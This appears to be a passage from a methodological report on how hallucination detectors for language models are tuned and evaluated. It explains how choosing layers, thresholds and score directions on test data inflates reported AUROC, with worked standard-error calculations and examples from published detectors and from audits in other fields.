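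The layer rule is int(L/2), half the number of layers, rounded down. For LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, the rule gives layer 16, but Chen and colleagues label the middle layer 17 in their results. They may have counted from a different point, since some software counts the input to the first layer as a layer. A list of settings should therefore state both the layer number and how the layers were counted.

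EigenScore also clips extreme activations in the second-to-last layer. It keeps the activations of 3,000 tokens in a memory bank, uses them to find the cutoffs for the highest and lowest 0.2% of values at each position in the vector, and sets any value beyond a cutoff to that cutoff. Chen and colleagues cite the three-sigma rule for the 0.2%. The rule supports a figure of roughly this size, since a normal distribution has about 0.13% of its values beyond three standard deviations on each side. Because the memory bank changes as the detector runs, an answer's score can depend on which questions came before it.

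Clipping extreme activations raised the AUROC of EigenScore from 0.793 to 0.804 on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a text, when the clipping limits came from the memory bank. It lowered AUROC to 0.781 when the limits came from the current question alone. The list entry "We clipped extreme activations" would therefore be too vague, because it omits how the limits were set.

Chen and colleagues compared several of these settings on datasets that also appear in their main results. They compared layers and token positions on CoQA, where layers near the middle did best, and tried six sample counts on Natural Questions, the set of real Google searches. This doesn't prove that they took their settings from the comparisons. They cite earlier work for using the last token in the middle layer, and they use ten samples in the main experiments despite concluding that 20 offer the best balance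 of accuracy and computation. Readers can't tell whether the comparison or the choice came first unless the researchers say so. Chen and colleagues also show that results fall sharply at temperatures above 1, but give no reason for choosing 0.5.

Chen and colleagues did use labels to set the threshold of −1.74. They chose it to maximise the G-mean, √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)), where the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the detector flags. The AUROC results don't depend on this threshold.

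### A prompted judge

A prompted judge has little or no formula, so its settings are mostly in the wording of the prompt and in how the reply is processed. The table compares four judges from the papers by Manakul et al. and Farquhar et al.

| Judge | What the judge model sees | What the prompt asks | How the reply becomes a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with a prompt | A sentence and one sampled passage | Whether the passage supports the sentence | Yes is 0, no is 1, anything else is 0.5, averaged over 20 passages |
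| Simple self-check | The text so far and a claim from it | Whether the claim is likely to be true | Yes or no |
| P(True), short answers | The sampled answers, the answer under test and up to 20 solved examples | Whether the answer is "(a) True" or "(b) False" | Probability of the token "a" |
| P(True), biographies | A question, newly sampled answers and the original answer | Whether the original answer is true | Share of "yes" in ten replies at temperature 1 |

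A paper could describe any of the four as "we asked a language model whether the answer was correct". But the judge for short answers sees solved examples with their true labels, so it is neither zero-shot nor label-free. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as supervised through its prompt. The biography judge uses ten replies because GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time. Its result can take only 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so many answers will be tied.

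The choice of judge model also matters. Manakul and colleagues gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT the same prompt, using four sampled passages per sentence. The two models gave different verdicts on 1,405 of 7,632 comparisons, or 18%. The final ranking was affected much less because averaging cancels many of the disagreements. Its match to the human ranking was 0.75 for GPT-3 and 0.76 for ChatGPT. In initial trials, a weaker version of GPT-3 and LLaMA could not do the task effectively. Those trials also count as alternatives tried, and the paper doesn't report what data was used in them.

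Some settings are easy to overlook because they seem like formalities. ChatGPT received the standard system message "You are a helpful assistant", while GPT-3 had none. The rule that an unclear reply counts as 0.5 affected few cases here, because GPT-3 answered yes or no 98% of the time, but it could affect many scores if the judge often refuses or hedges. The list should also include the exact version of the judge, because commercial providers update their models.

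### Which end of the score means "false"

The direction of a score is a setting with two options. A hallucination score should be high for answers that are probably wrong, but a judge's probability of "true" is high for answers it rates as correct, so it has to be reversed. Li and colleagues require every detector in their benchmark to give higher scores to riskier answers, so they use the judge's probability of "False". The direction can have a large effect, because reversing a score changes an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70.

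Theory often determines a score's direction. For example, semantic entropy should be high when the model is guessing. But theory can be wrong for a particular dataset. Chen and colleagues tested a score called Energy, which comes from work on recognising unfamiliar inputs. On LLaMA-13B's answers, its AUROC was 0.713 for TriviaQA and 0.360 for SQuAD, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions. Reversing the score for SQuAD alone would have raised that AUROC to 0.640. They kept the same direction for both datasets and reported the poor result, as an untuned evaluation requires.

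Manakul and colleagues found a similar reversal when they estimated GPT-3's token probabilities with other models. Sentences with lower estimated probabilities should be more likely to be inaccurate. With LLaMA-30B, average improbability had the expected positive correlation with human ratings of inaccuracy (0.22), but with OPT-30B the correlation was −0.32. A researcher who saw only the OPT-30B result might be tempted to reverse the score and then invent an explanation.

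The problem is harder to avoid when a method has no theory to give it a direction. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a pattern in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. It turns a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". Exactly one is true, but CCS has no labels showing which.

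The method first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements. This removes the obvious difference between the two words. It then fits a small classifier, called a probe, that turns the activations of each statement into a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement, CCS minimises the average over all questions of

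(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the first term is 0 and the second is 0.01. Swapping the two probabilities leaves both terms unchanged. CCS can therefore sort statements into two opposite groups, but the formula doesn't determine which group is true.

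Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy of both possible labellings on the test set and reported the higher one, which they disclose as a simplification. This is oracle selection, a choice that relies on the test results and that nobody could make in real use. A probe that was right 38% of the time would be reported as 62% accurate. When the probe separates the groups well, the shortcut does little harm, because a few labelled examples from elsewhere would show which labelling is correct. It matters more for weak probes, because no reported accuracy can fall below 50%. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models, but only about 62% for each of the two weakest.

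Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to tell, without labels, which of CCS's two groups contains the false statements. If CCS puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group CCS assigns this joint statement to is then the false group. They offer this as a solution in principle, and it depends on the model handling such combinations correctly.

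Apart from the direction, CCS shows that tuning doesn't have to involve labels. The researchers fitted the probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest value of the formula above. They used the same criterion to choose between the two halves of some models. CCS requires training because it fits a probe, but these choices relied only on unlabelled statements. However, a low value doesn't guarantee that the probe has found truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone, the most prominent remaining feature may not be the knowledge the researchers wanted.

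### Borrowed components

Like some of the uqlm scorers, SelfCheckGPT and the biography version of semantic entropy use a separately trained model, in both cases a DeBERTa model trained on the labelled sentence pairs of MNLI. Those labels record whether one sentence follows from another, not whether a language model's answer is true. A paper that uses such a model can therefore claim that its detector used no hallucination labels, but not that it used no labelled data.

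A borrowed model is a more serious problem if it has already seen the test data. One of the six models in the CCS study, T0, had been trained on nine of the ten datasets used for testing, including some of the test questions. When asked directly for the answer, T0 was 90.5% accurate after an adjustment for bias towards one answer, compared with an average of 67.2% for the other five models. Burns and colleagues knew what T0 had been trained on, so they could leave it out of their averages. Researchers often can't find out what a commercial judge model was trained on, and the entry in the list should then be "unknown".

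A borrowed component also has its own settings, such as the maximum length of text it accepts and the template that joins a question to an answer. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, put the question in front of each answer before comparing the answers with DeBERTa. Without the question, "Paris" does not entail "The capital of France is Paris".

### How quickly the versions multiply

Suppose a researcher is building a detector based on activations. The model has 32 layers. There are three possible token positions: the last token of the question, the last token of the answer, or an average over the answer. The researcher considers 5, 10, 15 or 20 repeated answers, and the score can point in either direction. The number of possible versions is

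32 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 768.

Three values of a constant such as α would raise this to 2,304. A program can try every combination with little computation, because the model's answers and activations only have to be saved once. Even a researcher who starts from one version and changes a single setting at a time would have 31 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 37 others to try. The best of many versions tends to look better than it is, by an amount that depends on how many there were, so the list has to include the alternatives as well as the final values.

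### A form for recording settings

Each row of the form records one setting, with its value, who chose it, what data the choice relied on and how many alternatives were tried. The person who chose it may have written an earlier paper, or a software library whose default nobody changed. The entry for data should name the dataset and the portion used, and state whether anyone used answer labels. Alternatives tried informally count too. Unknown entries should be marked "unknown", because a blank could be mistaken for "none".

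Filled in from the paper by Chen and colleagues, the form for EigenScore looks like this:

| Setting | Value | Who chose it | On what data | Alternatives tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | 10 | Authors, no reason given | Unknown; compared on Natural Questions, a test dataset | Six values compared, with 20 recommended |
| Temperature | 0.5 | Authors, no reason given | Unknown | Several |
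| Layer | int(L/2) | Authors, citing earlier work | Unknown; compared on CoQA, a test dataset | Several |
| Token position | Last token of the answer | Authors, citing earlier work | Unknown; compared on CoQA | Average over all tokens |
| Constant α | 0.001 | Authors, no reason given for the value | Unknown | None reported |
| Share of activations clipped | 0.2% at each end | Authors, citing the three-sigma rule | None reported | None reported |
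| Source of clipping limits | Memory bank of 3,000 tokens | Authors | Unknown; compared on CoQA and Natural Questions | Two other sources |
| Base of the logarithm | 10, judging by the printed scores | Unknown | None needed | None reported |
| Direction | Higher is riskier | Authors, from theory | None needed | None reported |
| Threshold for verdicts | −1.74 | Authors, by maximising the G-mean | Labelled answers, apparently from Natural Questions | Unknown |

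"Unknown" in the fourth column means that a reader can't tell from the paper whether Chen and colleagues tuned on test data. The people who ran an experiment could fill in most of these entries from memory, especially if they kept the form up to date as they worked.

A blank version for other detectors needs a few more rows. Rows that don't apply should be marked as such.

| Setting | Value | Who chose it | On what data, and with labels? | Alternatives tried |
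|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the detector | | | | |
| Prompt that produces the answers | | | | |
| Temperature and other sampling limits, for the tested answer | | | | |
| Temperature and other sampling limits, for repeated answers | | | | |
| Number of repeated answers | | | | |
| Each borrowed model, with its version and training data | | | | |
| Wording of every judge or entailment prompt, with any examples | | | | |
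| Treatment of refusals and unclear replies | | | | |
| Layer, and how layers are counted | | | | |
| Token position | | | | |
| Constants, clipping and normalisation | | | | |
| Rule for combining sentences, questions or samples | | | | |
| Direction of the score | | | | |
| Threshold for verdicts | | | | |

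## How choosing settings on test data raises the reported score

A detector's AUROC on a test set is its true AUROC, the value it would reach on an unlimited supply of similar answers, plus an error that depends on which answers are in the test set. If a researcher fixes one version of the detector in advance, the error is about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But when a researcher tries many versions and reports the highest score, the error probably raised that score, so the reported score is too high on average.

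The same thing happens with coins. If someone tosses 32 fair coins ten times each, the coin with the most heads will usually have eight or nine. That coin is still fair, so the expected number of heads in its next ten tosses is five.

### The standard error of AUROC

The standard error is the typical size of the error. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for it. They wrote for radiologists who compare scans of healthy and diseased patients, but hallucinated and correct answers can take the place of the scans:

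SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (n_H − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n_C − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n_H × n_C)}

Here θ is the true AUROC, n_H the number of hallucinated answers and n_C the number of correct ones. Q₁ is the probability that two random hallucinated answers both score higher than a random correct one. Q₂ is the probability that one random hallucinated answer scores higher than two random correct ones. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that two simple approximations work well for several distributions:

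Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ).

Suppose a test has 200 hallucinated and 200 correct answers, and the true AUROC is 0.70. Then Q₁ is 0.538, Q₂ is 0.576 and θ² is 0.49. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.21, 9.64 and 17.21, which add up to 27.06. Dividing this sum by 200 × 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.026. About two thirds of such tests would give an AUROC between 0.674 and 0.726.

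Some evaluations use tests of this size. *HalluSAE* (2026) evaluates its detector on 360 answers, half of them hallucinated, for which the formula gives a standard error of 0.027 at the same true AUROC. An uneven split increases the standard error. For the biography dataset of Farquhar and colleagues, which has 45 false claims and 105 true ones, it would be 0.049.

### The best of 32 equally good layers

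Now suppose that a researcher computes the AUROC for each of 32 layers on the 400 answers. Every layer has a true AUROC of 0.70, and the errors are independent. The largest of 32 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer should therefore show an AUROC of about

0.70 + 2.07 × 0.026 = 0.754.

The researcher would report 0.75 for a detector that will score 0.70 on new answers. A more general version of the calculation is

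expected overstatement = c × SE × √(1 − ρ),

where c depends on the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies it to a true AUROC of 0.70.

| Equally good versions tried | c | 400 answers, independent errors | 400 answers with correlation 0.9, or 4,000 with independent errors | 4,000 answers, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
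| 5 | 1.16 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.054 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 384 | 2.96 | 0.077 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The last row corresponds to the 768 versions counted in the previous section. Half of them only reverse the score, so they would never be chosen as the best version.

The assumption of independent errors is the least realistic one. Every layer scores the same answers, so an unusually easy set raises every layer's AUROC. Hanley and McNeil's second paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), corrects comparisons between AUROCs for the correlation that arises when they come from the same cases. Error shared by all layers doesn't change their ranking, so only the remaining error affects selection. If the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the remaining error has a tenth of the variance and therefore about a third (√0.1) of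 the standard deviation, which reduces the overstatement from 0.054 to 0.017.

Testing on ten times as many answers has the same effect, because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, to 0.0082 for 2,000 hallucinated and 2,000 correct answers. The number of versions matters less than either of these factors. Going from 32 versions to 384 increases the overstatement by less than half, while going from one version to two adds 0.015 in the small test with independent errors.

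The calculation also assumes that the versions are equally good. Choosing among versions on test data inflates the reported score most when their true performance is similar, because chance then largely determines which one scores highest. If one layer had a true AUROC of 0.80 and the other 31 had 0.70, the better layer would almost always score highest, and its reported score would be close to its true AUROC.

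Choosing settings on test data can also raise the score of a useless detector. At a true AUROC of 0.5, the standard error for the same 400 answers is 0.029, so the best of 32 useless layers should score about 0.56. If the researcher also uses the results to pick the direction of the score, that figure rises to about 0.57.

These are averages, and guarantees for the worst case are much weaker. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) describes a detector with two thresholds that its authors choose on validation data. They prove that, with high probability, the AUROC on new test data falls short of the validation result by at most

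2 × √[(log T₁ + log T₂) / n],

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of values tried for the two thresholds and n is the size of the smaller class. With ten values for each threshold and 200 answers in the smaller class, the limit is 0.30. With 2,000 answers it is 0.10. The limit depends on the same quantities as the expected overstatement, but it is too loose to estimate how inflated a given score is.

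### Why a confidence interval does not correct for the choice

Researchers often report a confidence interval, which they can find by drawing many random samples from the test answers and computing the AUROC for each. If they choose the layer first and compute the interval for that layer alone, the interval is centred on the inflated score. In the example, it would run from about 0.70 to 0.80, with the true AUROC at its lower edge. To get a correct interval, they would have to choose the layer again within every sample.

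The same applies to tests with shuffled labels. *PARALLAX* (2026), an audit of high detector scores, checks every AUROC above 0.85 by shuffling the test labels 30 times and scoring the finished detector on each shuffle. The average should be close to 0.5, and for one detector with an AUROC of 0.915 it was 0.500. This check helps the audit find scores that come from flaws in the datasets, but it would not reveal that somebody had chosen the layer on the test data, because that choice comes before the shuffling. If the program also picked the best of 32 layers after each shuffle, the average would rise to about 0.56 in the example above, revealing the problem.

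### When the chosen setting really is better

A setting chosen on the test data may score well because it suits that dataset, as well as by luck. Suppose layer 12 has a true AUROC of 0.76 on trivia questions and 0.70 on medical questions, while layer 18 has 0.70 on trivia and 0.76 on medical. Using either layer for both datasets gives an average of 0.73, while picking the better layer for each dataset gives 0.76.

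The extra 0.03 will persist in a larger test, and anyone who tests layer 12 on new trivia questions will get 0.76 again. But a hospital that has only unlabelled medical answers can't tell that it should use layer 18.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) lists different best layers for the same model on different datasets. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) finds no clear pattern in which layer is best and notes that finding it often takes a search.

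Oracle selection means picking the setting that scores best on the test data, so its score combines this real advantage with the advantage from luck. That score is legitimate as an upper bound. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, marks the oracle layer to show how close an automatic rule comes to it. The score is misleading when a paper presents it as the performance a user should expect.

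Testing on new questions from the same dataset would reveal whether a score was high by luck, but not whether it depended on a layer that happened to suit that dataset. To find out what score a user without labels would get, a researcher has to test the setting on a dataset that wasn't used to choose it.

### A tuned method against untuned baselines

A paper usually compares its new detector with older ones, called baselines. The researchers know their own detector best and spend weeks improving it, but they often run the baselines only once, with the settings from the original papers or software. This favours the new detector, even if the researchers don't intend it.

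Suppose two detectors both have a true AUROC of 0.70. Researchers test one version of the baseline and 32 equally good versions of the new detector on 400 test answers, with the new versions' errors correlated at 0.9, and report the new detector's best score. That score should exceed the baseline's by 0.017 on average, only because they tried more versions of the new detector.

Separate development data would remove that part of the lead, but not all of the unfairness. If a well-chosen layer would raise both detectors' scores from 0.70 to 0.74, but the researchers search for one only for their own detector, they will report a lead of 0.04. The 0.74 is a valid score, but the lead comes from tuning only one detector, so it doesn't show which idea is better.

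Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, reports exploring 130 variations of a new architecture before selecting two for further tests, including a comparison with baselines. Few papers report how many variations they tried, though readers need this number for the baselines as well as for the new method. Uneven tuning can also favor the baselines. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports results for two baselines at their oracle layers, so any benefit from choosing the layer goes to the competing methods.

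### The audit of metric learning

The best-known audit of these problems comes from metric learning, a neighbouring field that trains networks to turn images into lists of numbers so that similar images end up close together. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined four years of papers that claimed large advances, often more than double the accuracy of methods a decade older.

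Most of the papers had no development data. They trained on half the classes in a dataset and tested on the other half. They checked test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value. They also chose their settings by test accuracy.

The baselines were also weak. Many papers copied low scores for two classic methods, the contrastive loss and the triplet loss, apparently from a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a fraction of the available image pairs and triplets. That implementation also set the triplet loss's margin, the required gap between similar and dissimilar images, to 1, although the best value tends to be around 0.1. Some newer methods started from a better network. One widely cited paper compared its method, which used a network called ResNet50, with methods that used GoogleNet. Before any further training, ResNet50 matched 48.7% of images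 in a dataset of bird photographs to another image of the same species, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet.

Musgrave and colleagues then ran 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 on three datasets under equal conditions, with the same network for every method. For each method, a program tried 50 combinations of settings and judged each one by four-fold cross-validation on the training half of the classes. It divided those classes into four parts, trained on three and checked the result on the fourth, repeating this until each part had served once as the check. The researchers used the test half only after this search, and they averaged the results over ten training runs.

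The table shows the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, using the combined output of the four networks from cross-validation.

| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the other 13 methods |
|---|---|---|
| CUB200, birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars196, cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Many papers had claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss. In the audit results in this table, the largest improvement was under 5%, and the oldest method scored highest on the bird photographs.

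The audit corrected several faults at once, so its results don't show how much of the claimed progress came from choosing on test data rather than from poor baselines or better networks. The size of the exaggeration suggests that luck played a minor part, since selecting among similar versions seldom doubles a score, whereas a badly implemented baseline easily can.

### Evidence that large test sets withstand reuse

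Researchers in image recognition have tuned models on the same public test sets for years, so by the arithmetic above the models' scores should have become unreliable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could.

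Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts. The adaptivity gap comes from fitting models to the old test set. The distribution gap arises if the new images are harder. The rest is sampling error, which was too small here to explain the drop.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compared older and newer models to separate the effect of tuning on the old test set (the adaptivity gap) from the effect of a change in the images (the distribution gap). Newer models had benefited from more years of tuning on the old test set, so if tuning had inflated their scores, their lead over older models should have shrunk on new images. Their lead grew instead, with each extra percentage point on the old test set corresponding to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10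 and 1.11 points for ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

Harder images are therefore the more likely explanation. Recht and colleagues found that changing how they picked images from the same pool could shift average accuracy by about 14 points. They could not rule out that reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by a similar amount, because the ranking would stay the same.

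A second study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), avoided the problem of harder images by analysing 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Entrants see their public score after every submission and can adjust their models to it, but they learn their private score only when the contest ends. The difference between the two scores estimates how far the entrants overfitted the public part.

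The differences between public and private scores were small, even in a contest with 35,247 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, which were the most likely to have benefited from luck, Roelofs and colleagues found gaps of about one percentage point in two of the four contests they examined most closely, and in one of these the private score was higher.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on data from a particle-physics experiment in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth in the final one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, shows other contests in which public and private scores diverged, though some were chosen because their gaps were the largest.

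### How far the reassurance reaches

The exceptions Roelofs and colleagues found matter most for hallucination detection. Apart from contests with a faulty split, the large gaps occurred where the test sets were small. One had a public part of 90 examples, and two had private parts of 209 and 100. Another had about 4,000 recordings, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, but caution that a firm recommendation would need broader research. A test with a few hundred answers is far below this, and a dataset with thousands of claims from a few documents may be effectively smaller than it looks.

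A safeguard against overfitting may not be enough when there is little data. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting in small samples even under the Ladder, a scheme that limits what entrants can learn from public scores.

Another reason for caution is that the firmest results on Kaggle concern accuracy. The 40 contests scored by AUROC looked similar, but Kaggle had not published the data needed for error bars, so the researchers couldn't separate overfitting from noise. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) also cites evidence that test sets with more classes are harder to overfit. Test sets for hallucination detectors may therefore be easier to overfit than ImageNet, because they have two classes rather than 1,000.

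An effect of one percentage point may matter when comparing detectors, even if it is too small to matter in a contest. In Li and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, the averages for black-box, gray-box and white-box methods were within 0.006 of one another. Overstating one group's average by 0.01 would be enough to change the order.

However, some hallucination studies use several thousand answers, and many versions of a detector behave almost identically, both of which reduce the inflation. As the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* indicates, reusing a test set does less harm when the models are similar, because their errors are correlated. Going by the table above, comparing five neighbouring layers on 4,000 answers would inflate the score by about 0.003, too little to change most conclusions. The real advantage of a well-suited setting can still be much larger,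 and neither the Kaggle study nor the new image datasets measured it.

### What is known about hallucination detectors

As of October 2026, there seems to be no audit of many published hallucination detectors that compares settings chosen on test data with settings fixed in advance. The closest is one team's check of its own work. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) built a detector for answers that should be based on retrieved documents. A separate language model reads the documents, the question and the answer, and a small trained classifier uses that model's activations to estimate the risk of unsupported content. The researchers then average this estimate with an older detector's score.

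Rathmayr and colleagues report that they chose the weights for the average by comparing 21 options on the 2,700 test answers. The best option gave the older detector a weight of 0.45 and reached an AUROC of 0.9240, compared with 0.9236 for equal weights, which need no search. The choice had a larger effect on F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which was 0.820 with the chosen weights and 0.804 with equal weights. When they chose the weights on a random half of the answers and tested them on the other half, F1 still improved by 0.012, so most of the improvement was real for that dataset.

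They also tried all 84 combinations of the 21 weights and four reading models. In each of 400 random splits, they picked the combination that scored best on one half and scored it on the other. On average, the score on the first half was too high by 0.002 in AUROC and 0.007 in F1. If the 84 combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, Hanley and McNeil's formula would predict an overstatement of about 0.02 in AUROC. The measured value is about a tenth of that, probably because nearby weights rank the answers almost identically and some reading models are better than others.

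This result is reassuring for a similar search on a similar number of answers, but less so for a test of 400 answers. It doesn't cover everything the team tried, since they had scored about 944 configurations on the test set. It also doesn't measure what happens when a setting is applied to another dataset.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) provides more limited evidence. For one model and dataset, one random set of layers matched or beat the specially chosen layers on precision, recall and F1, so the choice of layers contributed little to the detector's success there.

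### Signs that settings came from the test data

Readers can look for the following signs in a paper and its code. Most of them also have an innocent explanation.

- **The paper reports the best of several settings but describes no development data.** The researchers may have used part of the training data and forgotten to mention it.
- **The setting changes from one dataset to the next.** This is normal if each dataset has its own development portion. Without one, somebody must have had another reason for the different values, and the paper should give it.
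- **The main result uses the exact peak of a graph drawn from test scores.** The researchers may have fixed the value first and drawn the graph later to show that it was a good choice.
- **An unusual value appears without a reason.** A weight of 0.45 or layer 17 suggests a search more strongly than 0.5 or the middle layer does, but it may come from an earlier paper.
- **The code loops over settings, computes AUROC with the test labels and keeps the maximum.** This is strong evidence if the saved maximum is the number in the paper. The loop may also have produced only a graph or an oracle ceiling.
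- **The code computes max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC).** It then picks the direction of the score from the test labels.
- **The code finds the threshold with the best F1 or accuracy on the test answers.** The reported F1 or accuracy is then a ceiling.
- **The new detector has settings for every dataset and the baselines have defaults.** The baselines' scores may also match an earlier paper to the last digit, which suggests that the researchers copied them.

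Code can reveal choices that a paper leaves out. Musgrave and colleagues found a comment in one project's code saying that freezing part of the network raised accuracy on the bird photographs by two points. The project's paper did not mention this. Published code may still be an incomplete record, because researchers often delete failed attempts and leave only the final values in a configuration file.

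A good record of how settings were chosen shows whether test data was used. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) reports choosing the layer for each dataset using labelled answers from the other datasets, and using neither labelled answers nor the test set from the target dataset. *HalluSAE* reports using 1,260 training answers and cross-validation to choose one setting. Rathmayr and colleagues did use test results, but they identify which settings this affected and estimate the effect.

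Many papers don't report whether the researchers chose settings on test data. The entry in the form from the previous section is then "unknown", and a reviewer who needs to know can ask the researchers to fill it in. The omission doesn't show that they tuned on test data, but the paper alone can't support a claim that the evaluation was free of tuning.

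## How to choose settings and a threshold without test labels

Researchers can choose a setting without test labels by comparing options on a separate set of labelled answers, following a rule that needs no labels, or keeping a value that worked on other datasets. All three methods prevent them from inflating the test score by picking the setting that happens to do best on the test set. The methods differ in what a user would need to repeat the result, and therefore in what researchers can claim.

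### A small labelled development set

The first way is to label some extra answers as a development set, compare the settings on it, and score only the best one on the test set. This works with a development set of any size, because having too few labels leads to worse choices, which lower the test score rather than inflate it.

With 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, the standard error at a true AUROC of 0.70 is 0.052, twice the figure for the 400-answer test in the previous section. Suppose a researcher uses these 100 answers to choose between two layers with true AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72. The better layer will score higher about 80% of the time if the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and about 65% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. If the gap between the layers is 0.06, these figures rise to over 99% and about 87%. With 100 labels, a researcher can therefore usually rule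 out a bad layer but will often fail to pick the better of two good ones, though in the first example that mistake lowers AUROC by only 0.02.

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, use a development set of about this size for a detector that otherwise learns from unlabelled answers. The detector works as follows:

1. It takes the activations at the last token of each unlabelled answer and subtracts the average over all answers.
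2. It finds the k directions along which the answers vary most.
3. It scores each answer by (σ₁p₁² + … + σₖpₖ²) / k, where p₁ is the answer's position along the first direction and σ₁ measures how much the answers as a whole vary along it.
4. It provisionally labels answers above a cut-off as hallucinated and the rest as correct, then trains a small classifier on these labels.

The method assumes that most answers are correct and that hallucinated ones lie further from the centre.

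HaloScope trains on unlabelled answers, but choosing its settings takes labels. Du and colleagues describe the framework as needing no human annotation, yet they chose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off by comparing detection results on 100 validation question-answer pairs, which requires answer labels. HaloScope still performs well for so few labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it reached an AUROC of 0.786 with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on true labels for all the training answers.

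The choice of where in a layer to read activations does not seem to have come from the 100 pairs. Each layer has an attention step and a feedforward step, and a detector can take its activations after either step or at the layer's output. Du and colleagues compared the three places and used the layer output for LLaMA but the feedforward step for OPT, another family of models. They write that they based their main experiments on this comparison. The best figures in the comparison are identical to the main results, which suggests that they made the choice on test data. For OPT-6.7b, switching from the layer output to the feedforward step raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.732 on TruthfulQA and from 0.757 to 0.810 on TydiQA-GP, a reading-comprehension dataset. HaloScope would still have beaten its baselines with the layer output, but by only 0.004 on TydiQA-GP.

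### Counting all the labels

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) also uses labelled answers to train its detector, TSV. An earlier section mentioned TSV's poor results on answers from an unfamiliar model. TSV adds a learned vector to the activations of an intermediate layer, and training adjusts this vector until the labelled correct and hallucinated answers form two separate clusters at the final layer. The method then gives provisional labels to unlabelled answers, in the same proportions as the labelled set, adds the 128 it is most confident about to the training set, and trains again.

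The TSV paper highlights a result with 32 labelled examples, but that number counts only the training labels for TruthfulQA. The other three datasets use 64 each, and each of the four also uses 100 labelled pairs to compare AUROC during validation. The total is therefore 132 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 164 for each of the others. On TruthfulQA answers by LLaMA-3.1-8b, TSV still reached an AUROC of 0.842 with these few labels, close to the 0.855 it reached when Park and colleagues labelled every training answer.

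TSV's results also depend on the number of provisional labels it keeps. Park and colleagues use 128 in all their main experiments, but they report test AUROC for four other values. On TriviaQA, 128 is the best of the five, at 0.840, and the values on either side give 0.828 and 0.822. SAPLMA, an activation-based detector, reached 0.837 with fully labelled training data, so TSV's lead over it depends on this setting. On TruthfulQA, a larger number would have given 0.847 instead of 0.842. The researchers therefore didn't pick the best value for each dataset, although they may have chosen 128 for all of them after seeing these results.

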